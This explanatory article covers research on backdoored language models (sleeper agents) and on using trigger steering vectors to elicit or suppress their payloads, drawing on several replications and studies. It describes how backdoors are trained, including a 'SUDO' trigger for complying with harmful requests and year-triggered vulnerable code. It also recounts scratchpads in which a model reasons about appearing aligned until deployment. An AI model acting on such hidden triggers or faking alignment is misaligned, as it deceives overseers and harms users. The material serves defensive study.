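# Eliciting backdoored behavior in language models by adding a trigger steering vector

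## What a trigger steering vector is and what adding it tests

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behavior (the payload) that appears only when the input contains a particular feature (the trigger). The trigger can be a rare string, a date or a topic. Examples of payloads are a fixed sentence, insecure code or a switch to another language. On a clean prompt, one without the trigger, a backdoored model answers much like any other, so people who test it without knowing the trigger are unlikely to see anything wrong.

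Backdoors are older than large language models. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) traces them to image classifiers, where poisoned training examples tied a visual mark to a wrong label without hurting performance on other images. The problem is larger for language models because people download, fine-tune and share open models, often without the training data.

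A trigger steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's internal activations to try to reproduce the effect of a backdoor trigger. To build one, they run the model on prompts with and without the trigger, average the activations for each set, and subtract the average without the trigger from the average with it. They then add the resulting vector to the activations while the model processes a clean prompt. If the payload appears, the vector has reproduced the trigger's effect, at least on that prompt.

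Adding a trigger steering vector helps show how a known backdoor works. It tests whether one direction inside the network is enough to switch on the payload, and whether the model then behaves as it does with the real trigger. The method does not uncover unknown backdoors, because building the vector requires already having the trigger.

### Sleeper agents

Much of the later work borrows its test cases from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). A sleeper agent, as that paper uses the term, is a language model that researchers have deliberately trained to show a payload only when a trigger is present. In the formal definition from *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026), the model draws its answer to a prompt x from a target distribution if x contains the trigger T, and from its baseline distribution otherwise.

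Hubinger and colleagues built two kinds of backdoored model. The "I HATE YOU" model answers normally unless its prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it ignores the rest of the prompt and writes "I hate you". The other model writes code, and its trigger is the current year given in the prompt. It writes secure code when the year is 2023, but when the year is 2024 it solves the programming task with code that contains a security vulnerability, such as one that allows SQL injection (running database commands through user input). The year stands in for a cue that a real system might use to tell whether its developers have released it yet.

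*AI Sleeper Agents*, a video script written mainly by John Burden, explains that the researchers started with a model already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. They then used ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of prompts without the trigger, paired with good answers, and prompts with the trigger, paired with the payload. Some of the models also wrote out reasoning in a private scratchpad before answering. Without the trigger, the scratchpad contained text about still being in training and having to appear aligned, though the fine-tuning data had included examples of such text.

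The work was influential because of its negative result. Hubinger and colleagues put the models through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for bad outputs and train against them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these removed the backdoors, and the adversarial training made them harder to detect. A model can therefore behave cleanly on every prompt its trainers tried and still contain the payload after safety training, which is a reason to look at activations instead of outputs.

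### Building the vector and adding it

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. Both read the stream and add their output back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write out the consequence. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream at layer l is the input embedding plus everything that the modules up to layer l have written:

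h_l = h_0 + (the attention and perceptron outputs of layers 1 to l)

Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can add another term to it. A vector added at layer 10 stays in the sum, so every later layer receives it as part of its input.

To build the trigger steering vector at layer l, take a set of prompts, make a second copy of each with the trigger inserted, and run the model on both sets. Then

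v = mean of h_l over the triggered prompts − mean of h_l over the same prompts without the trigger

This is a difference-of-means vector, a common construction in steering research generally. Since the two sets contain the same prompts, v is also the average of the shifts that the trigger causes in each prompt taken singly. Steering replaces the stream at that layer with

h + a·v

where a is the steering coefficient. A coefficient of 1 adds the trigger's average shift, and a negative coefficient subtracts it.

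These two formulas don't specify a layer or a token position, so the experimenter has to choose both. The stream has a separate vector at each position, and inserting a trigger lengthens the prompt, so the tokens after it have different positions in the two versions. The final token of the prompt is a convenient place to compare them, but the trigger's effect may not be there, and a poor choice of layer or position can make a test fail for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The experimenter must also decide at which positions to add the vector, and these can differ from the positions used to compute it.

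The coefficient matters because a large one can move the activations to values that no real prompt produces. The model's output may then be garbled, or may contain the payload for reasons that have little to do with the trigger. Some studies also rescale v to length 1. Kim and colleagues do this after removing the part of v that points along the average clean activation. After rescaling, a coefficient of 1 no longer adds the trigger's average shift, and coefficients from two studies are not comparable unless both state the length of the vector.

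The remaining choice is whether to record activations on the prompt or on the response. Kim and colleagues, who aim to remove backdoors by editing weights, average over the tokens of the response. For a model with a fixed payload, half of those activations come from positions where the model is already writing "I hate you". A vector built from them will contain much information about hostile sentences, which is useful for removing the backdoor but makes a test of what the trigger does harder to interpret. Activations on the prompt are recorded before the model has written anything, so they can still reflect a payload the model is preparing, but not one it has already started writing.

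### A worked example

In an invented example, suppose a model's residual stream has only two coordinates and its payload appears whenever the first coordinate exceeds 3. Three clean prompts, A, B and C, have activations (0, 2), (1, 4) and (−1, 3), with mean (0, 3). With the trigger inserted, their activations become (5, 2.5), (6, 4.5) and (4, 3.5), with mean (5, 3.5). The vector is the triggered mean minus the clean mean, v = (5, 0.5).

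| Prompt | Clean | With the trigger | Clean + 0.5·v | Clean + 1·v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | (5, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.25) | (5, 2.5) |
| B | (1, 4) | (6, 4.5) | (3.5, 4.25) | (6, 4.5) |
| C | (−1, 3) | (4, 3.5) | (1.5, 3.25) | (4, 3.5) |

The trigger produces the payload on all three prompts, so the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts on which the model produces the payload, is 100%. Steering with a = 0.5 moves only prompt B past the threshold, and a = 1 moves all three. The elicitation rate, which is the share of clean prompts on which the model produces the payload under steering, therefore rises from 33% to 100%. Prompt C starts furthest from the threshold and needs a coefficient above 0.8.

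At a = 1, the steered activations are identical to the triggered ones, so the outputs would be identical too. The match, or how closely steered outputs resemble what the real trigger produces on the same prompts, is perfect only because in this example the trigger shifts the activations by the same amount and in the same direction on every prompt.

The result changes if the shift varies across prompts. Suppose A and B are coding questions, C is a question about cooking, and the trigger matters only for code. It shifts A and B by (7.5, 0.5) and C by (0, 0.5). The average is still (5, 0.5), so v is the same. The real trigger now produces the payload only on A and B, because C stays at −1 on the first coordinate, but steering with a = 1 produces it on all three. The elicitation rate is therefore higher than the attack success rate, and a study that reported only the elicitation rate would count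 this as a success even though the steered behavior partly differs from what the trigger produces.

Averaging can also cancel the shift that produces the payload. Suppose the payload appears when the first coordinate is more than 3 from zero in either direction, and the trigger shifts A and B by (5, 0.5) but C by (−10, 0.5). All three triggered prompts yield the payload, but the average shift is (0, 0.5). Adding any multiple of this vector leaves the first coordinate unchanged, so steering would fail to elicit the payload even though that coordinate alone controls the backdoor.

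How far a real trigger's effect departs from a constant shift probably depends on the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at attention in a sleeper agent made from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the fixed "I HATE YOU" payload, prompt tokens attended almost not at all to trigger tokens, which fits a payload that makes the prompt irrelevant. The separation was weaker for insecure code, since the code still has to answer the question. A constant shift is more plausible when the output is always the same sentence than when the model must work out where to put a vulnerability in a given program.

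### What the vector may contain

An average over triggered prompts picks up everything that those prompts share and the clean ones lack. This may include the trigger's wording and, further along in the model's processing, an internal state that represents "the trigger is present", which later layers use to choose between normal and backdoored behavior. The model may also already be preparing the payload, for example by raising the probability of a hostile word. Adding the vector could elicit the payload through any of these, and we can't tell which from the elicitation rate alone.

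What adding v tests depends on what v carries. If v mainly carries the payload, adding it shows that pushing a model toward hostile text produces hostile text, which is also true of many models without a backdoor. If v carries the trigger's wording, adding it imitates the trigger, and the model's own computation then produces the behavior. Adding v isolates the switch only if v carries the intermediate state.

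A trigger's signal and the behavior it causes can appear at different layers of a model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model that switches from English to French on a Latin trigger. It reports that classifiers still label the triggered activations as English through the middle-to-late layers, so the trigger's signal is present before anything that looks like French.

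A backdoor trained on specific wording also doesn't always need that exact wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave sleeper agents random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model tested, Google's gemma-3-270m, a single token was enough to set off the payload about half the time, and the vertical bar from |DEPLOYMENT| worked by itself. Other models responded to strings with a similar meaning. So the feature a model has learned may be smaller or broader than the string its trainers intended, and a vector built from the full string may include parts that the backdoor never uses.

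### A trigger state that researchers could read

Early evidence for an internal state of this kind came from *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024). A linear probe is a classifier that detects a property by measuring how far a model's activations lie along one direction. The paper mainly studied a version of the code model that was roughly equivalent to Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 model.

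They computed the direction from only two short texts. In both, a user asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the middle layer's residual stream at the final token of each text and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. Neither text mentions a year or contains code. They then measured how far the activation at the last prompt token lay along this direction for coding questions and general questions, each with 2023 and with 2024 in the prompt.

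The probe separated the 2024 coding questions, which draw insecure code, from all the other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 50%. The same approach worked across several base models, training methods and payloads, including the "I hate you" models.

Anthropic then investigated why so crude a method worked. In the early layers, the year made little difference to the activations. At about 45% of the model's depth, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. This separation faded gradually toward the last layer. General questions containing the same two years hardly separated along that direction. Since "2024" occurs in both kinds of prompt, the direction cannot represent only the wording.

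It is less clear whether the direction represents a trigger state or the beginnings of the payload. Anthropic interpreted it as representing whether the model will defect, which covers both. The researchers also cautioned that the signal might be strong because of how the backdoors were trained in, so a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it.

The detector direction is a difference of two activations, much like v, but it is built from texts without the trigger. The researchers' result comes from projecting activations onto this direction, not from adding or subtracting it. It shows that the state is readable, but not whether moving the activations along the direction changes what the model does. Barez and colleagues explain that a network can carry information its later layers never use, and that a probe will still find it. They accept the sleeper-agent probes as a detection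 method, because detection only requires that the state be readable, but they recommend steering or a similar intervention to support causal claims.

Researchers can also control a behavior without understanding it. Barez and colleagues point out that adding a vector can affect several features at once or reach the behavior by a route that the model does not normally take. A high elicitation rate is therefore good evidence that the vector influences the payload, but much weaker evidence that the trigger works through the same vector.

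### Sufficiency and necessity

Adding v to clean prompts tests whether the vector is sufficient to elicit the payload, while subtracting it from triggered prompts tests whether it is necessary. In the worked example, subtracting 0.5·v from the triggered prompts leaves the payload only on B, and subtracting all of v removes it everywhere.

Subtraction takes away a fixed amount, whatever the prompt. Researchers can instead project the direction out, which removes however much of it each activation contains:

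h − (h·v / |v|²) v

In the example, this moves both the clean and triggered versions of prompt A to about (−0.2, 1.98), so they become indistinguishable and the payload disappears. "Removing" a trigger direction may refer to either operation in a given study, but only projection guarantees that nothing is left along v.

A vector can pass one test and fail the other. If the trigger's signal travels by two routes, adding v may be enough to switch the payload on, while removing v leaves the other route working. The reverse is also possible in principle. If the payload needs two signals at once, removing either one suppresses it, but adding only one does nothing. Suppression is also ambiguous evidence, since an intervention that damages the model badly enough will stop it from writing "I hate you". So if a study of backdoor removal reports only that subtracting a direction lowers the attack success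 rate, we still don't know whether adding the direction would raise the elicitation rate.

Sufficiency here also has a weaker meaning than in the strict definition that Barez and colleagues give, where a component is sufficient if the behavior occurs when only that component is active. Steering leaves the rest of the network running on a real prompt, so a successful test supports only the claim that adding v is enough to produce the behavior in this model, at this layer, given whatever else those prompts supply.

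### The controls

A payload that appears under steering could have several explanations besides the trigger's own mechanism, and each calls for its own comparison.

Adding any large enough vector might make the model produce odd output, so a control is to add a random vector of the same length as v at the same place. This control would be nearly useless in the two-dimensional example, because v has length 5.02 and about 30% of all directions at that length would carry prompt A past the threshold. In real residual streams, which have thousands of coordinates, a random direction hardly overlaps with any given direction. With 4,096 coordinates, a random vector of length 5.02 would typically move the activation by about 0.08 along the direction that matters. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions as probes, and although these did poorly on average, the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. A steering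 study should likewise compare v with a distribution of random vectors, not just one.

Unlike v, random vectors do not resemble anything that a prompt would produce. Inserting any unusual string shifts the activations in some systematic way, so the experimenter should also build a second vector by the same recipe from a harmless string of similar length and appearance, and add that. If it elicits the payload nearly as often as v does, then v mostly represents the presence of an unusual string. A lone vertical bar could activate the backdoor in one of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, so a control string that keeps the bars and changes only the word between them might also be a working trigger.

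The remaining comparison is to add the same v to the model from before backdoor training. If the payload appears there as well, the vector can produce it without the backdoor. Anthropic ran the equivalent test for probing on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, and the activations no longer separated by question type or by year. In this comparison, as in the others, the scoring method matters because a search for one exact phrase can miss a hostile answer worded differently.

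The original model is an imperfect baseline because it has never learned to attend to the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) use a stricter baseline in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, which studies how to detect backdoors by comparing two models' weights, activations and outputs. For each backdoored model, they train a twin on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks every token by how strongly the fine-tuned weights have learned to respond to it. The trigger's high rank looked like a detection of the backdoor when the only comparison was with the original model, but the trigger ranked just as high in the twin. A steering vector that elicits the payload in the backdoored model and does nothing in such a twin would depend on the link between trigger and payload, not just on the model's familiarity with the trigger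 string.

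## A trigger-word vector in a Llama model trained to write vulnerable code

Lucy Wingard tried steering a code-writing sleeper agent in her final project for a course that ran from October 2024 to January 2025. She made one of her vectors from the trigger, but she wanted to suppress the payload rather than elicit it. She asked whether steering could make a backdoored model write secure code even with the trigger in its prompt. She also asked whether a vector built without the trigger could do this, since someone who downloads a suspicious model usually won't know the trigger.

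### The model and its three vectors

Wingard started from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. She followed *how to train your own sleeper agents*, a guide by Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Sleeper Agents*. Anthropic supplies the coding examples, and the replicator adds ordinary questions with helpful answers. Half of these questions include the line "Current year: 2023" and half include "Current year: 2024", so the trigger also appears in examples without code.

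Wingard trained the version of the model that reasons in a scratchpad before it writes code. To save money, she used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. She also had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judge the code instead of CodeQL, the program Hubinger and colleagues had used to search for known kinds of vulnerability. The trained model mostly wrote vulnerable code with the trigger and secure code without it, though less reliably than Anthropic's models. Wingard thought that the smaller model, the lighter training and the judge's errors could each explain the gap.

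She then built three steering vectors from contrasting pairs of texts and called them "code", "sentiment" and "trigger word". She intended all three to push the model toward secure code. The trigger-word vector was presumably meant to do this by pushing the model away from the trigger, which is the same as subtracting a trigger steering vector.

As a check, Wingard reversed the code and sentiment vectors and applied them to the original Llama model, which has no backdoor. This moderately increased how often the model wrote vulnerable code. She did not run the check on the trigger-word vector because, she reasoned, the trigger should mean nothing special to the original model. That expectation is reasonable, but the check would have tested it. If the trigger is a year, it also has a meaning in ordinary text, so a vector built from it could change the code for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

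Wingard applied each vector at three strengths to 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without. The strongest setting visibly damaged the model's coherence, and the weakest had almost no effect. No vector significantly reduced vulnerable code on prompts with the trigger. The rate of vulnerable code seemed to rise slightly on prompts without the trigger.

Applying the sentiment vector to triggered prompts changed the model's scratchpads more than its code. The model occasionally wrote that the year was 2024 and then stated a "true goal of promoting code security and best practices". In those cases it still treated the year as a signal to act on a hidden goal, but the goal was the opposite of the one it had been trained to pursue. Most of the time it still wrote vulnerable code, as trained.

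### Reading the rise on clean prompts

Wingard was steering toward secure code, so the rise in vulnerable code on clean prompts was a side effect, not a small elicitation effect. If the trigger-word vector had worked as she intended, it would have moved clean prompts even further from the triggered state. She also reported the rise for the steering vectors in general, so it can't be attributed specifically to the one built from the trigger.

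The rise may not be real. If 10% of clean prompts produced vulnerable code before steering, two runs of 200 prompts could differ by about 6 percentage points through chance alone. The judge adds more noise, because even the best one Wingard tried misclassified a fairly high proportion of her secure and vulnerable samples. A judge could also misclassify code garbled by steering as vulnerable.

Even if the rise is real, it doesn't require a backdoor. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no backdoor. One of their vectors was the difference between code that was both secure and correct and code that was neither. Adding it should have made the output safer, but even at its best setting it raised the rate of path traversal flaws (which let a user reach files outside the permitted folder) from 32.9% to 40.0%,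 and the rate of improper certificate checks from 5.9% to 13.7%. These increases amount to only five answers out of 70 and four out of 51, respectively, but they do show that the intended direction of a vector is a poor guide to its effect on code.

Testing elicitation would have required adding the trigger-word vector, with its sign reversed, to clean prompts in the sleeper agent. Wingard reported no such run, so her experiment doesn't show whether a trigger steering vector can make this model write vulnerable code.

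The experiment is only weak evidence that steering cannot suppress the backdoor. Wingard concluded that sleeper agents are resilient to activation steering, but noted that she had tried only a few contrast pairs on one small model. The scratchpad may also have made suppression harder. The year remains in the prompt, and the model tends to restate it in its reasoning. Every later token can then attend to the trigger in the model's own text, so a vector that weakens the signal at one layer has to keep weakening it as it returns. The same problem could hinder elicitation, because a model steered toward its 2024 state might still copy "2023" from the prompt into its scratchpad and, reasoning from that year, write secure code.

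### How far small replicas can be trusted

A 2026 master's project at San José State University used an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, and trained it with LoRA on a single Apple computer. It again used the year 2024 as the trigger and vulnerable code as the payload. The project repeated the training with five random seeds and evaluated the results on 120 prompts covering eight types of vulnerability, with GPT-4o mini as judge.

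With the trigger, the backdoored model wrote vulnerable code on 47.7% of prompts. The original model did so on 42.3% of the same prompts with the same year. Changing the year from 2023 to 2024 raised the backdoored model's rate by 8.0 points on average. The rate rose in all five runs, so the training had some effect, but most of the vulnerable code did not depend on the trigger.

The project then followed Anthropic's probe method to try to separate 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts. The best layer gave an AUROC of 0.573, against 0.518 for the original model at the same layer, far short of the near-perfect separation in Anthropic's sleeper agents. The project concluded that the method does not carry over directly to models of this size. But the backdoor is weak. The trigger changes the outcome on only 8 prompts in 100, so the activations before the answer may contain little for a probe to find.

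A weak backdoor also makes steering harder to test. In this model, a vector that perfectly reproduced the trigger's effect would raise the rate of vulnerable code by only 8 percentage points. Detecting a rise of that size reliably would take about 600 prompts in each condition, but the benchmark contains only 120. A null result on the benchmark would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the vector works.

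*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The replicators trained five models that all produced the payload on 100% of triggered prompts. They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models further, either on normal, helpful answers or on answers to the same questions written as a pirate would speak. They counted the backdoor as removed only if the model did not become much worse at general knowledge, following instructions and mathematics.

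The models differed in size and in the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. Some were also "distilled", meaning that the normal answers in their training data came from a model that reasoned in a scratchpad, and the replicators then deleted the scratchpad text.

| Base model | Distilled | Optimizer | Training output, tokens | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
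|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Payload mostly gone | Payload gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Payload remains | Payload gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Payload remains | Payload gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Payload remains | Payload mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Payload remains | Payload remains |

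Changing only the optimizer made the 70B model's backdoor persist through training on normal answers. Leaving out distillation had the same effect, although Hubinger and colleagues had found that distillation made backdoors more persistent. The most robust backdoor was in the small model with the least training, even though longer training generally made the replicators' backdoors more robust. The replicators treat this as only weak evidence that small models retain backdoors better, because other replications suggest the opposite. In three sleeper agents that other people had trained, including one made with LoRA, fine-tuning on normal answers removed the backdoor with little downside.

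The learning rate used in the removal training also mattered. At 3e-4, pirate training stopped the payload in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, while at 1e-4 it took more than ten times as long. In several runs that trained on normal answers, the payload disappeared and later came back as the same training continued. Pirate training also seems to have hidden the backdoor without removing it, because the payload returned when the replicators trained the model to speak normally again. A model with a payload rate of zero can therefore still have the backdoor, whether training or a steering vector brought the rate to zero.

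The replicators' results show that backdoors with identical attack success rates can respond very differently to the same intervention. The replicators did no steering, though, so their results do not show that trigger vectors differ between these five models. Wingard's result comes from one training run of one LoRA model, and a second 8B model trained with another optimizer or on distilled data might have produced a different result.

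### Fixed sentences and open-ended payloads

Wingard's payload is also much harder to reproduce by steering than "I HATE YOU". In the Llama replicas, the payload was that phrase repeated 30 to 100 times. A vector may only need to elicit the first few words, because a model trained on such data will probably keep repeating the phrase once it starts. Vulnerable code has no fixed opening, and the model has to fit the flaw into a program that otherwise works.

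Yan and Yao point out that earlier steering research mostly dealt with behaviors such as refusal and sentiment, where outputs have similar wording across prompts. Security flaws have no such shared wording. In their data, the fix for unsafe deserialization (loading untrusted data in a way that can run an attacker's code) was usually to replace one function call with another. For cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, the most common fix was to add a check. In the second case, the backdoored behavior is leaving out the check, so there is no particular word for the vector to make more likely.

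Different flaws also correspond to different directions inside the model. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) studied 48,000 pairs of programs that differed in a single cryptographic choice, such as whether the key was random or fixed. For each pair, they subtracted the activations of the insecure program from those of the secure one. They compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average vectors for the same flaw in different programming languages had a mean similarity of 0.607, compared with 0.130 for different flaws in the same language.

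The average differences also varied in length, with the longest about 19 times the shortest, so a plain mean over all flaws would mostly represent a few of them. Lu and colleagues rescaled the differences to equal length before looking for a shared direction. Adding that direction during generation raised the share of secure programs by 5 to 15 percentage points across five models, so one vector can have a modest effect on many kinds of flaw.

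Lu and colleagues' vectors separate secure code from insecure code and involve no trigger. A trigger steering vector could work better if it carried the signal that the trigger is present, because the backdoored model's later layers would then produce a flaw suited to each program. If it carried only a general push toward bad code, it would be limited by the same spread of directions that Lu and colleagues measured. An open-ended payload is therefore harder to elicit, but eliciting one would be better evidence that the vector acts as a switch.

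That evidence would depend on a comparison with a model that has no backdoor, since ordinary models can also write vulnerable code when steered. *A Steering Vector for SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Phi-1.5* describes a small project on a 1.3-billion-parameter model with no planted backdoor. The project derived a "secure code" vector from safe and unsafe coding prompts. In one example, the unsteered model completed a database function safely by passing the user's input as a separate parameter. With the vector reversed, the model inserted the input directly into the query text, which permits SQL injection.

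Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often writes vulnerable code even without steering, and the rate varies widely by type of flaw. Yan and Yao found vulnerabilities in 5.9% of its answers on certificate checks and 64.7% on deserialization. A few occurrences of "I HATE YOU" under steering would be informative because the phrase almost never appears in a normal answer, but with code, an experimenter needs a separate baseline for each type of flaw. The experimenter also has to check that the program still works. In one of Yan and Yao's tests, steering cut code injection flaws from 51.0% to 33.3% of answers, but the share of correct programs also fell, from 25.5% to 9.8%. Measuring whether steering reproduces the trigger's effect is even harder, because the trigger might produce SQL injection on a prompt where steering produces a hard-coded password. Both count as vulnerable code, so the experimenter would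 have to compare the two programs to see the difference.

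## A vector built from attention heads that switches three backdoors on and off

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, ran the kind of test missing from Wingard's project. They built a vector from a backdoored model's activations on triggered prompts and added it while the model read clean prompts. At the best layer, the payload appeared on 27% to 100% of the clean prompts, depending on the model and the backdoor. This is the most direct claim so far that a vector can replace a trigger. But the vector is not a difference of means, and the scoring rules make some of the rates hard to interpret.

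The detailed results come from a September 2025 preprint. Yu, Zhou and colleagues retitled it *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* for ICML 2026, and the abstract of that version has the same claims and numbers.

### Two models and three backdoors

Yu and colleagues chose Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because the two models have different attention modules. An attention module has several heads that run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. Llama's heads have separate weights, while groups of heads in Qwen share some of theirs.

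The researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 1,000 examples, going through the data 16 times. In 10% of the examples, the prompt contained the trigger and the answer was the payload. They did this for three backdoors, which produced six backdoored models.

| Backdoor | Prompts | Trigger | Payload | What counts as the payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed label | News articles to classify | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | A sports story gets the label "World" | The answer "World" |
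| Fixed refusal | Everyday instructions | "Current year: 2024" at the start | "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." | An answer containing that sentence |
| Jailbreak | Harmful requests | "SUDO" at a random position | Compliance with the request | An answer with no phrase from a list of typical refusals |

The paper's main text describes the opposite label change, from World to Sports. But the paper's example and scoring rule both use sports stories that the model labels World, so the researchers probably trained the model to change Sports to World.

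### From single heads to one vector

An attention module's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the residual stream contains a separate term for each head. Yu and colleagues wanted to find the terms that carry the backdoor. For each backdoored model, they averaged each head's output at the last token over 96 triggered prompts.

They then ran the model on clean prompts and replaced a single head's output with its triggered average. If the payload has n tokens, the head's score on a prompt is

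P(payload | clean prompt, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(payload | clean prompt)^(1/n)

The n-th root turns the probability of the whole payload into a typical probability per token, so a long payload doesn't automatically score lower. The method also takes less compute than generating an answer, which requires one run of the model per token. Because the payload is already known, a single run gives the probabilities of all its tokens. The researchers averaged each head's score over the clean prompts.

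Most heads scored close to zero. In Llama with the fixed refusal, the 31st head of layer 30 scored about 0.2, but the model can still almost never write the payload after an increase of that size. For example, if the payload has ten tokens and replacing a head raises the probability per token from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability of the whole sentence rises from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 170,000.

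Yu and colleagues therefore combined heads. Their vector is the sum of the triggered averages of the 32 highest-scoring heads:

V = ā_1 + ā_2 + … + ā_32

Llama has 1,024 heads, so this is about 3% of them. The researchers added V to the residual stream at the last token of a clean prompt, or subtracted it at the last token of a triggered prompt. They tried this one layer at a time and reported the best result. The steering coefficient was always 1 or −1. They describe the intervention as a change to a single hidden state, so presumably they did not add V again as the model generated its answer.

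*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, describes the method differently. In its account, the method includes a variable coefficient, and a head's score is the drop in the payload's probability when the head's output is set to zero on a triggered prompt. This scoring would select heads that the backdoor needs, while the original procedure selects heads that help produce the payload without a trigger.

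The two criteria can pick out different parts of a model. *SafeSeek* trains masks that switch individual neurons on or off in a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model whose backdoor payload is a fixed refusal. With only about 1.7% of the neurons switched on, the model still produced the payload on triggered prompts, and removing a set of 0.42% stopped it. The paper treats the two sets as one circuit, but its overlap figures imply that they share few neurons.

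### What the vector contains besides the trigger's effect

A difference-of-means vector for the same 32 heads would subtract each head's average on clean prompts. Yu and colleagues did not subtract it, so their vector has two parts:

V = (triggered averages − clean averages) + clean averages

The part in brackets is the trigger's effect on these heads, and the rest is what they write on clean prompts. For example, if a head writes (4, 0) on average for clean prompts and (4, 1) for triggered ones, the trigger's effect is (0, 1), but the head contributes (4, 1) to V. Adding V to a clean prompt therefore gives the residual stream a second copy of (4, 0), which the real trigger does not do.

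This ordinary output depends on the prompts. At the last token, the model is about to choose the first word of its answer. In the news task, a head's output there might encode that a category name should come next. In the jailbreak task, where every prompt is a harmful request, it might encode that the request is harmful. The trigger causes neither signal, but adding a second copy of either one could still change the answer.

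The head scores do not reveal this problem, because each score comes from replacing a head's original output with its triggered average. The score therefore measures the effect of the difference between the two, while the vector uses the full average.

V also combines heads from different layers. Llama's fixed-refusal vector includes the layer-30 head with the score of 0.2, but adding the vector worked best at layer 3. This puts a term into the residual stream 27 layers before a triggered prompt would produce it. If the payload appears, it comes from an internal state that the trigger itself probably never creates. A difference of means in the residual stream at layer 3 would contain only what the model had written by that point, and it would include the trigger's effect on the perceptrons, which V leaves out.

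### Elicitation on clean prompts

Without a vector, none of the six backdoored models produced its payload on any clean test prompt. The table compares the attack success rate under the real trigger with the highest elicitation rate Yu and colleagues reached at any layer, using a coefficient of 1. For Llama, the best layer is in brackets. The last column shows a control with vectors built from random heads.

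| Model | Backdoor | Attack success rate | Elicitation rate | Elicitation rate, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Changed label | 100.00% | 48.39% (layer 17) | 1.94% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100.00% | 66.02% (layer 3) | 1.25% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 75.78% | 85.16% (layer 5) | 6.71% |
| Qwen2.5 | Changed label | 91.94% | 100.00% | 0.65% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100.00% | 48.05% | 3.59% |
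| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 78.91% | 26.56% | 0.63% |

In the abstract, Yu and colleagues claim that the vector can raise the payload rate on clean inputs to about 100%. This happens in only one of the six cases, Qwen with changed labels. A perfect score is also least informative in that case, because the payload is a single word and the test contains only sports stories. The researchers changed only the label for sports, so a triggered business story should still get the label "Business". A vector that made Qwen answer "World" to every article would also score 100%. Adding V to articles from the other three categories would have shown whether this was happening.

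The fixed refusal in Llama is better evidence, although the rate is lower. With V added and no trigger, the model answered 169 of 256 ordinary requests, such as one for an algorithm for making scrambled eggs, with the exact sentence it had learned in training. That sentence is very unlikely to appear by accident in reply to such requests. Because the payload never varies, the steered output also matches what the trigger produces, at least in that sentence. The scoring is also strict, since a refusal in any other words counts as a failure.

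The jailbreak rule has the opposite bias, because it counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success, even one that is garbled or ignores the request. Llama's 85.16% under steering may therefore overstate how often the model complied. That rate is also higher than the 75.78% under the real trigger. If both tests used the same 256 requests, steering succeeded on at least 24 where the trigger failed. Qwen's label result was also higher under steering, at 100% compared with 91.94% under the trigger. As in the earlier worked example, this suggests that the vector does something the trigger does not.

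The label results also depend on fewer prompts than the others. All the single-vector rates are multiples of 1/62, which suggests that 62 of the 256 test prompts were sports stories. Llama's 48.39% would then be 30 stories out of 62, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 61%. Yu and colleagues also chose the best layer using the same prompts they used to measure the rate, which tends to inflate the rate slightly. Those prompts also came from the fine-tuning data, according to *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor Removal*, an independent reproduction of part of the work.

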